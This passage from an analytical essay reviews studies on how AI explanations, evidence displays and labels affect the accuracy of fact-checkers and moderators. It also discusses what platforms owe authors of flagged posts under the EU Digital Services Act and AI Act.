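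Confidence scores alone did not help much. One fact-checker asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said a score of 70 percent alone would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as that a cited report's author had often had papers retracted. If the evidence needed for a verdict is not online, a system could help by identifying what is missing, so the fact-checker knows which expert to call. Seven of the ten fact-checkers also wanted to know what data the system had learned from, partly because many tools work poorly outside English or with African accents.

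The fact-checkers needed much less explanation from tools that only suggest claims to check, because a poor suggestion does them little harm. One had worked out for himself that his tool picked sentences with numbers and words such as "highest" or "most". Warren and colleagues list feature importance among the explanations people need only for this stage of fact-checking. For a verdict, they list the evidence, the reasons for uncertainty and the path of reasoning instead.

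Ten interviews can show what professionals ask for, but not whether having it would make them more accurate. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which written explanations helped lay people identify false information but did not help journalists.

### Labelled phrases in hate speech

Few experiments have involved working moderators. For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 Snapchat moderators who had experience reviewing abusive posts. Each judged whether 2,400 English posts broke the platform's rules. A third of the posts appeared alone, a third with the general text of the rule they seemed to break, and a third with labels on the relevant phrases. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and the comparison as dehumanising.

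The labelled phrases reduced the average decision time from about 18.14 seconds by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent. Over 1,000 posts, that would save 22 minutes out of about five hours. The general rule text had no measurable effect on speed, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. With the labels, nine moderators became significantly faster, thirteen did not change significantly and three became slower. All three had seen the labelled posts first, before they had got used to the material.

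Neither format changed the moderators' accuracy, even when the explanation was wrong. Calabrese and colleagues included harmless posts with labels that made them look like violations, as well as hateful posts with incorrect labels. The moderators made about 2,000 judgements on harmless posts in each format, so a large rise in wrongful removals would probably have shown up. This suggests that experienced reviewers can use explanations without being easily misled.

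However, the labels came from human annotators, the researchers added errors to them, and 80 percent of the explanations were correct. The best published model for producing such labels had an F1 of only about 53 out of 100. Moderators might ignore labels that were wrong that often, or lose time on them.

Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, tested labels that a model had produced. They used the language model GPT-4o to create training examples, then trained a smaller model to mark the intent of a phrase, such as a threat or an attempt to demean, or the group it mentioned. They recruited 100 people through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks. The paper's ethics statement calls the participants professional moderators, but this way of recruiting makes it doubtful that most of them were. Each judged about 63 posts:

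| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 67% | 27.0 |
| Intent labels | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random intent labels | 66% | 38.3 |
| Group labels | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random group labels | 64% | 39.5 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 |

The intent labels raised accuracy by 12 points, while random ones did not help, so the gain came from the labels' content and placement. People with intent labels were more accurate than the classifier, which was right on 70 percent of the posts. They took six seconds longer than people who saw only the post, whereas the Snapchat moderators had become faster. Experience may explain the difference, because moderators who already know the rules have less to learn from a label and can use it mainly to find the relevant phrase.

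It is harder to tell how much the labels improved people's judgement. Marking a phrase as a threat nearly tells people that the post is hateful, and Carvallo and colleagues do not report how accurate someone would have been by calling every labelled post hateful. They also do not separate correctly labelled posts from incorrectly labelled ones.

Both experiments concern hate speech, where the post contains most of what a moderator needs. A label on a dehumanising comparison marks the words that break the rule, but a label on "reverses diabetes" in the lemon-water post would only mark the claim that needs checking. The gain in accuracy therefore probably doesn't carry over to judging whether a post is true.

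Some of the other findings may apply to misinformation work. Specific labels are likely to be more useful than general warnings, and a label such as "medical claim" could help reviewers sort posts or find an existing fact-check of the same claim. But saving a second or two matters much less when the reviewer must then read a clinical trial.

### Written explanations when the system is wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared written explanations with the passages they were based on. Eighty online workers judged 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool others. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had based on the same paragraphs.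 A fourth group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

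Overall, people judged 74 percent of claims correctly with explanations, 73 percent with passages and 59 percent with neither. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.53 with passages. At those speeds, someone with explanations would judge about 59 claims an hour and get 15 wrong, while someone with passages would judge 24 and get 6 wrong.

The averages were similar, but people made very different kinds of mistakes. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were right only 35 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, so they don't seem to have checked the wrong ones more carefully.

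When people saw the passages as well as ChatGPT's explanation, they were right in 43 percent of the cases where ChatGPT was wrong. That was not significantly better than with the explanation alone, and they took slightly longer than with the passages alone. Showing arguments for both sides made people more accurate when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation would have been wrong, but less accurate when it would have been right.

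When people who saw only an explanation caught a mistake, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled a claim false and then listed facts that supported the claim. A newer model would probably be wrong less often, but its mistakes might be harder to notice because its explanations would contradict themselves less.

These results do not separate the effect of ChatGPT's reasons from the effect of its verdict. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing explanations with labels alone. In the experiment, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. Some people saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason written by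 GPT-3. For some headlines, the researchers had GPT-3 write a reason supporting the wrong answer. They call these explanations deceptive, but a system could also produce them by mistake.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation made both effects worse, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

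Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty and emotion may be why. The rating scale could also produce this result. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. So the comparison is weak evidence that false reasons are more convincing than true ones.

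People found deceptive explanations less credible when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons, so teaching reviewers to look for faulty logic may help. But a false explanation can still be logical, as in "Lemon juice restores the body's insulin, and restoring insulin reverses diabetes, so lemon water reverses diabetes." The first statement is false, and a reviewer needs medical evidence to reject it.

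### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed comparison of such displays comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The researchers had screened the workers for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. A separate group of trained raters provided the correct answers.

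The researchers built an AI fact-checker that divides a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains how they relate to each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict from the valid runs. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. The system was right on 87.7 percent of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, less often than people were.

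This suggests it is sensible to let the AI judge the sentences it is confident about and have people judge the rest. People then receive the sentences on which the AI's advice is least reliable, so Jain and colleagues tested which parts of the AI's work to show them. One group had no help, and nine others each saw a different display, with about 72 people per group. Eight displays showed different combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The ninth showed two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

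The table gives the results for three of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 percent figure is not in the paper's text but follows from its other figures. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of these sentences, so 86 percent accuracy on them contributes 52 points to the overall 69.8. The remaining 17.8 points must come from the 39.5 percent of sentences the AI got wrong, and 17.8 / 39.5 is about 45 percent. The same calculation reproduces the overall figures in the other two rows.

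Search results with selected quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused overreliance when it was wrong, so the overall gain was small and could be due to chance. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, even without reasoning.

Search results alone made no significant difference, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the AI's selection of relevant quotations. The opposing arguments didn't help either. They filled twice as much space as any other display, and people may have ignored them.

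The quotations may have done no harm partly because the AI can find good evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. For example, it might find a trial showing slightly lower blood sugar and conclude that lemon water reverses diabetes. A person who sees only the quotation can notice that the trial doesn't support that claim.

The results for the quotations are less certain than they appear in the table. In a single comparison, chance would produce an overall difference at least this large about 2 times in 100, but the researchers compared nine displays against the group that had no help, which made it more likely that at least one would differ this much by chance. When they repeated part of the experiment with a bonus for accuracy, raters scored 72.4 percent with quotations and 68.9 percent without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did not reduce overreliance on the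 fuller display.

The study found no harm from the quotations, but it could have missed a drop in accuracy of three or four points, because each group made only roughly 470 judgements on sentences the AI got wrong. All nine displays slowed people down, and the search results took the longest to use.

### Practice removed the benefit

In a later round, the same pool of raters had more experience checking facts, and their accuracy without help on the uncertain sentences rose from 67.3 to 74.1 percent. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0 percent.

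The AI was still right on only 60.5 percent of these sentences, so as raters improved, following its advice could correct fewer of their mistakes and cause more new ones. A platform that tests a display on new recruits could therefore choose one that later makes its experienced reviewers less accurate.

Practice also affects the paper's main result. Letting unaided people decide the uncertain sentences raised the accuracy of the whole process from 87.7 to 89.3 percent, and giving them quotations raised it to 91.3 percent. But the people with quotations had more practice, so the quotations may not account for all of the last two points. Sending uncertain sentences to people also improved accuracy in the later round, but the quotations added only 0.2 points, raising accuracy from 90.3 to 90.5 percent.

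### When evidence is always one click away

A newer experiment found no sign that written explanations cause overreliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 online workers eight claims each. Every claim came with an AI verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. One group saw no further explanation, another saw a written reason for the verdict, and a third saw a written account of why the AI was certain or uncertain. By design, the AI was wrong about half of the claims. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

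| Written explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reason for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Account of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. If we count it as a good decision to use a right verdict or reject a wrong one, all three groups made good decisions between 68 and 70 percent of the time.

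All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document, and 64 percent opened both for every claim. In earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, which linked to outside pages, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked the links. But the written explanations reduced reading. In the group without them, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups.

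Some participants said they used the documents to catch errors in the AI's reasoning. Sun, whose thesis includes the study, concludes that people often used evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Sun's conclusion is based on participants' comments, and since all the groups could open the documents, the experiment doesn't show how participants would have decided without them.

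The researchers had hidden the documents' sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess the sources anyway, and several took statistics as a sign of quality. On a real platform, the same habit could lead people to trust a false document because it contains precise numbers. The fact-checkers' request to see sources therefore matters even when the full text is available.

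### Why the two results may differ

Jain and colleagues found overreliance on explanations with verdicts, while the 2026 experiment found that written explanations made no significant difference. One reason may be that the studies used different comparisons. In the 2026 experiment, every group saw the AI's verdict, so the researchers measured only what an explanation added to it. Jain and colleagues compared their displays with no AI help, so their figure includes the effect of the verdict. This probably explains only part of the discrepancy, because a verdict alone did not cause significant overreliance in their study.

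The studies also asked participants to make different decisions. In a pilot study, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true, but they concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research. This drew attention to whether the AI was reliable and gave doubtful participants a safe option. Jain and colleagues let raters skip a sentence but discouraged it, so most had to decide whether the sentence was accurate.

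The evidence in the 2026 experiment was also easier to check, because there were only two documents and the explanations quoted or summarised them. The researchers had also edited the explanations for consistency and length. By contrast, Si and colleagues gave people ten passages alongside ChatGPT's explanation, and accuracy was still only 43 percent when ChatGPT was wrong. Providing evidence may not be enough if checking it takes too much effort.

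Finally, the 2026 experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People accepted wrong verdicts four percentage points more often when the verdict came with a reason. But each group made only about 276 decisions on wrong verdicts, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small decrease to a 12-point increase. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

### How often the system has to be right

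Suppose that without a display, reviewers are right about 70 percent of posts when the system is right and 60 percent when it is wrong. A new display changes these figures to 85 and 40 percent. Reviewers gain 15 points in one case and lose 20 in the other, so the overall effect depends on how often the system is right. If that share is $p$, the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$15p - 20(1-p) = 35p - 20$$

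This is zero when $p = 20/35$, or about 57 percent. If the system is right on 80 percent of posts, the display raises overall accuracy by 8 points. If it is right on 50 percent, the display lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. For any display that helps when the system is right and harms when it is wrong, the break-even share is

$$p = \frac{\text{loss when wrong}}{\text{gain when right} + \text{loss when wrong}}$$

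We can apply the formula to the published experiments:

| Display | Compared with | Gain when the system is right | Loss when it is wrong | Break-even share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's explanation (Si and colleagues) | Claim alone | 26 points | 14 points | 35% | 78% |
| ChatGPT's explanation (Si and colleagues) | Passages | 8 points | 19 points | 70% | 78% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | No help | 15 points | about 17 points | 53% | 60.5% |
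| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | Quotations without verdicts | 7 points | about 19 points | 74% | 60.5% |

In both experiments, adding the AI's conclusions beats showing evidence alone only if the system is right in at least roughly 70 to 75 percent of cases. ChatGPT was slightly above this level, and Si and colleagues found that people were almost equally accurate with explanations and with passages. Google DeepMind's system was below it on the uncertain sentences, where people did better with quotations alone. The experiments used different people and tasks, so the range is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why their results favoured different displays.

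The system's accuracy has to be measured on the posts that reviewers will see. Google DeepMind's system was right 87.7 percent of the time overall, which by this calculation would easily justify showing its reasoning. But if reviewers receive only its uncertain cases, the relevant figure is 60.5 percent. The calculation also assumes that people use the display the same way regardless of the system's accuracy. If they learn that a system is usually right, they may follow it more often and lose more when it is wrong.

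Some errors also do more damage than others. If an error on a post the system gets wrong does twice as much damage as an error on one it gets right, the loss in the invented example counts as 40 points instead of 20, and the break-even share rises from 57 to 73 percent.

### Testing a display before use

A platform can find these numbers by running a trial on posts from reviewers' normal queue. Fact-checkers should establish the correct answers without seeing the system's output, because showing them a post's original verdict could make the system look more accurate than it is.

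The next step is to assign reviewers at random to four groups: one with no help, one with evidence alone, one with the verdict alone, and one with the verdict, a written explanation and the evidence. A fifth group with the verdict and evidence but no explanation would show what the explanation adds. Reviewers should make the same decision as in their normal work, because the 2026 pilot study found that changing the question can change what people pay attention to.

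As in a trial of highlights, the platform should separate the posts the system got right from those it got wrong. It helps to divide the mistakes into true posts labeled false and false posts labeled true, because reviewers may catch one kind more easily. The platform should also record how long decisions take and whether reviewers open the evidence. If a display speeds up decisions only because reviewers stop reading the sources, they may miss more of the system's mistakes.

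The number of mistakes the system makes again limits what the trial can detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60 to 40 percent, each group needs about 100 independent judgements on posts the system got wrong. Detecting a fall from 60 to 55 percent takes about 1,500. A smaller trial may find "no significant harm" even if accuracy does fall.

The platform should then repeat the trial after reviewers have used the display for some weeks, and keep a comparison group without help, since reviewers' unaided accuracy may have improved. It should also repeat the trial whenever it updates the system or changes which posts go to reviewers. For example, if a new version handles more of the easy posts itself, the system could become more accurate overall while its advice on the remaining posts gets worse.

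## What to tell the person whose post was flagged

People whose posts are flagged need different information than reviewers do, because they have to decide whether to contest the decision and on what grounds. A useful notice identifies the claim at issue, the rule the platform applied and the evidence against the claim. It also explains what part automation played, what the platform has done to the post and how to appeal.

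Telling the post's author which claim the platform objected to lets them reply that the post never made it. If software attached an existing fact-check to the post, an author who is told this can reply that the fact-check is about something else.

### Two notices for the lemon-water post

Suppose a fact-checker has rated the lemon-water post False and the platform has reduced its reach. Both notices below are invented, including the evidence. The first lists SHAP values:

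> We flagged your post as likely misinformation. It scored 0.87, and our threshold is 0.80. The average post scores 0.12. These factors account for the difference:
>
> - Your Page's record: +0.27
> - "Share before they delete this": +0.22
> - "Doctors stunned": +0.14
> - Sceptical comments: +0.09
> - Speed of sharing: +0.06
> - "lemon water reverses diabetes": +0.03
> - Everything else: −0.06

The post's author could object that fact-checkers have since withdrawn one of the ratings against her Page, or that plenty of true posts ask people to share them. Even if both objections are correct, they don't show that lemon water reverses diabetes. If she has a clinical trial that supports her claim, this notice doesn't prompt her to send it. The medical claim has one of the smallest numbers on the list, so she might reasonably conclude that the platform has little objection to it.

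She also can't tell from the +0.27 whether correcting her Page's record would remove the flag, because a SHAP value does not measure the effect of a single change.

The second notice contains no SHAP values:

> An automated system selected your post of 3 November for checking, and a human fact-checker rated it False because it states that lemon water reverses diabetes. The post cites no study. The fact-checker found one trial, in which 40 people without diabetes had slightly lower blood sugar after drinking lemon water with a meal. The trial did not test lemon water as a treatment. Two diabetes specialists told her that nothing in lemon juice could reverse the disease. Her article links to the trial and quotes both specialists. Under our misinformation rule, we reduce the reach of posts that fact-checkers rate False, so we are showing yours lower in feeds throughout the EU, with a link to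 the article, for as long as the rating stands. We have not removed it or restricted your Page. You can appeal free of charge within six months. In your appeal, you can tell us if we have misread your post, applied the wrong rule or overlooked evidence, and attach anything you want us to consider. A member of staff will review it. You can also take the dispute to a certified settlement body or to court.

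Now the author can cite a trial that the fact-checker missed, or argue that the specialists were wrong. She can also say the post was a joke and should have been rated Satire. If the platform has also stopped her Page's advertising income, she can point out that the notice mentions no such penalty. A reviewer can check each objection without knowing anything about the classifier.

A platform can't send the second notice until someone has checked the post. If it demotes the post on a prediction alone, it can at least say so: "An automated system predicted that your post may contain misinformation. Nobody has checked it yet. We are showing it to fewer people until a fact-checker reviews it or seven days have passed."

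### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) regulates online services in the EU. Article 17 requires a platform to send the author a statement of reasons when it restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. Restrictions include removal, demotion and stopping payments. The duty applies "regardless of why or how" the platform imposed the restriction, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

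The third paragraph of Article 17 lists what the statement must contain:

| Item | What the platform must state | Would a list of influential words satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | What it did to the post and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long | No |
| (b) | The facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a user's report or its own investigation | Partly, if it relied only on the score |
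| (c) | Any use of automation in finding the post or making the decision | No, because the list does not show whether a person was involved |
| (d) | For allegedly illegal content, the law and why the post breaks it | No |
| (e) | For a breach of the platform's terms, the rule and why the post breaks it | No |
| (f) | How the author can seek redress | No |

An attribution comes closest to meeting item (b). When a platform demotes a post because of its score, the features that produced the score are arguably among the facts the platform relied on. Once a fact-checker has rated the post, the rating is the main fact, and the attribution explains only why the post was sent to the fact-checker. For item (c), a notice such as "An automated system selected your post for checking. A person rated it" is more useful than any list of words.

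Article 17 does not explicitly require the platform to identify the claim or give the evidence against it. If the platform's rule is to demote whatever fact-checkers rate False, it could argue that "a fact-checker rated this post False" is a sufficient reason under item (e). Article 17's fourth paragraph weakens that argument because it requires the information to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and good enough for the author to use the routes of redress effectively. An author can hardly contest a rating without knowing which claim it covers.

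Some flags may also fall outside the article. A label that leaves a post's reach unchanged, as Meta's "Missing Context" label usually does, is not clearly a restriction. A platform might argue that a temporary demotion before a fact-check is a precaution, because it has not yet decided whether the post breaks its terms. But the author still loses readers during the demotion, so the stronger reading is that she should get a statement.

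### How appeals work

Under the DSA, authors have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Small companies are exempt from this part of the law. The platform can use software to help handle complaints, but it cannot rely on automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. An author who loses can go to an independent dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator. Its decision does not bind the platform, but the author can still go to court.

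An appeal is of little use if the person appealing can't submit evidence. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission was right, the person who wrote the lemon-water post could not have attached her clinical trial to an appeal, however good the notice she received.

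Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, with personal data removed, to the Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. Researchers can use it to see how often platforms report using automation and which restrictions they impose. It is much less useful for judging whether flags are correct, because platforms write the entries themselves and the entries do not record what happened on appeal. Platforms publish counts of complaints and reversals in separate transparency reports. Logora's *Statement of reasons* distinguishes these aggregate reports from the individual explanation that Article 17 requires.

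The share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a platform flags 1,000 posts and 100 of the flags are wrong. If half of the 100 wrongly flagged authors appeal, along with 5 percent of the other 900, there are 50 + 45 = 95 appeals. Reviewers who decide every appeal correctly will reverse 50 of the 95, or 53 percent, although only 10 percent of the flags were wrong. The other 50 wrong flags stay in place because nobody appealed them. The platform would have to recheck a random sample of all its flags to estimate the error rate.

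Better notices could raise the success rate of appeals by persuading authors with weak cases not to appeal, or lower it by encouraging more people to try. A platform could test whether its notices work by randomly assigning authors to different versions and counting how many wrong flags each version helps to correct.

### The Kyiv monastery posts

In June 2026, Meta labelled accurate posts about a Russian attack on Kyiv as false. Overnight on June 15, a drone had hit the cathedral roof at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a UNESCO-listed monastery. Pro-Russian accounts then shared fake images of photographers waiting on nearby rooftops as supposed proof that Ukraine had staged the strike (Euronews, 2026).

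The news agency AFP fact-checked two of these images and a third that showed the cathedral burning at night. All three appear to contain SynthID, a hidden watermark for images made or edited with AI, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026). The third image had spread widely among people who believed it was real. A spokesperson for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine had posted it during the attack after someone sent it to him, and many Ukrainian news outlets republished it.

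Facebook and Instagram first restricted posts containing the third image, including one by the Kyiv Independent. Facebook then began labeling posts with authentic photographs and accurate accounts of the fire as "false information", citing AFP's fact-check. It ranked these posts lower, stopped recommending them and, in some cases, stopped them from earning money. Meta removed the ratings and told the Kyiv Independent that they had been wrongly applied because of a technical error.

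The immediate cause was therefore that Meta's systems attached a human fact-check to the wrong posts. Nothing in Meta's explanation or the labels indicates that a classifier had scored the posts as likely to be false. Because the labels cited a specific fact-check, the fault was probably in the process that finds copies of rated content and applies the same rating to them, but Meta did not say what had failed.

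SHAP values from a misinformation classifier would have been useless to these users because, even if the values accurately explained a score, that score would have had no known connection to the label. A platform has to establish which part of its system made the decision before it chooses an explanation method.

Nataliia Shknieieva, who lives in Sydney, shared news of the damage on Facebook and soon received a notification saying that Meta's fact-checking partner had judged her post false, according to SBS Language's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026). Someone in her position would naturally try to prove that the attack happened, which AFP had never denied. A more useful notification would have said something like, "Our system matched your post to a fact-check of three images that appear to be AI-generated. The fact-check does not dispute that the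 attack took place." If her post contained none of those images, she could then simply have said so.

People who posted the third image needed a different notice. The image does appear to be AI-generated, so labeling it was reasonable, but people could easily take "false information" to mean that the monastery had not burned. A notice that identified the image as the problem would have let posters replace it with a real photograph and keep the report. Some Ukrainians suspected deliberate censorship. The academic Serhii Shumylo wrote that Facebook seemed to be running "a targeted operation" to block reports of the bombing.

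Article 17 of the DSA would have entitled authors in the EU to most of the missing information, including how Meta had used automation. It offers little to someone in Sydney or Kyiv, because the DSA covers only services provided to people and organisations in the EU.

### Does the AI Act give authors a right to an explanation?

The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation, but it almost certainly does not cover misinformation classifiers on platforms. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, people can ask an organisation that used an AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if all of these conditions hold:

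- The decision relies on a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The closest entry, in the last area, covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. This entry depends on intended purpose, and a classifier that demotes false claims about polling stations is intended to find posts that may be false, even though it may also affect an election.

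The Act's history supports this narrower reading. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend content to the high-risk list in Annex III, but the final law left them out. In May 2026 the Commission reviewed Annex III and concluded that it needed no immediate changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amendments adopted that summer added no high-risk uses either (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). The same software could still be high-risk if, for example, police used it to assess the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation.

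Some researchers who study explainable fact-checking assume that the Act requires more. Schmitt and colleagues, for example, cite Article 13, on transparency, and write that the Act requires AI systems to give users meaningful explanations. Article 13 applies only to high-risk systems, so someone would first have to show that a fact-checking tool is one. Even then, it requires the developer to inform the organisation using the system. On a social network that organisation is the platform, so the author of a flagged post would receive nothing under Article 13.

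The second and third conditions are also obstacles. Losing some readers for a week may not be significant enough to meet the second, though losing an income might be. On the third, Article 17 of the DSA already entitles authors to reasons for many restrictions, so Article 86 adds less. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right will probably have limited practical effect in general, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with a similar right in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

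The right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, the date Austria's social affairs ministry had given in a consumer manual (Sozialministerium, 2025). But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027. In December 2026, therefore, the right formally applies without the classification it depends on, and it is unclear whether anyone could enforce it during this gap. Even after the gap, the Act will generally cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

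Under the Omnibus, regulators of AI built into very large platforms start with the DSA's risk assessments and audits. An author in the EU who wants to contest a flag should therefore start with Article 17 of the DSA.

### How much should a platform disclose?

In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, an umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues for disclosure. It says that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they don't know the reasons, and that companies using opaque systems escape scrutiny. Platforms answer that detailed reasons can help people avoid detection.

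The platforms' concern is a better argument for withholding a list of features than for withholding the claim, the evidence or the rule. The second lemon-water notice doesn't reveal how the classifier scores posts, yet it gives the author far more useful information than the first. A platform that has acted on a score alone does face a conflict between explaining its decision and withholding the features, because the classifier's reasons are the only ones it has.

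A 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union suggests a way to handle such cases. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company could explain the assessment by showing how different data would have changed the result. If it considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she should see.

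The ruling concerns personal data and credit, so it does not directly settle what a platform owes the author of a demoted post. But a platform could follow the same approach by giving a dispute settlement body the full attribution and the author a simpler result. For example, it could rescore the lemon-water post without the Page's record and tell the author whether the post would still have been flagged.
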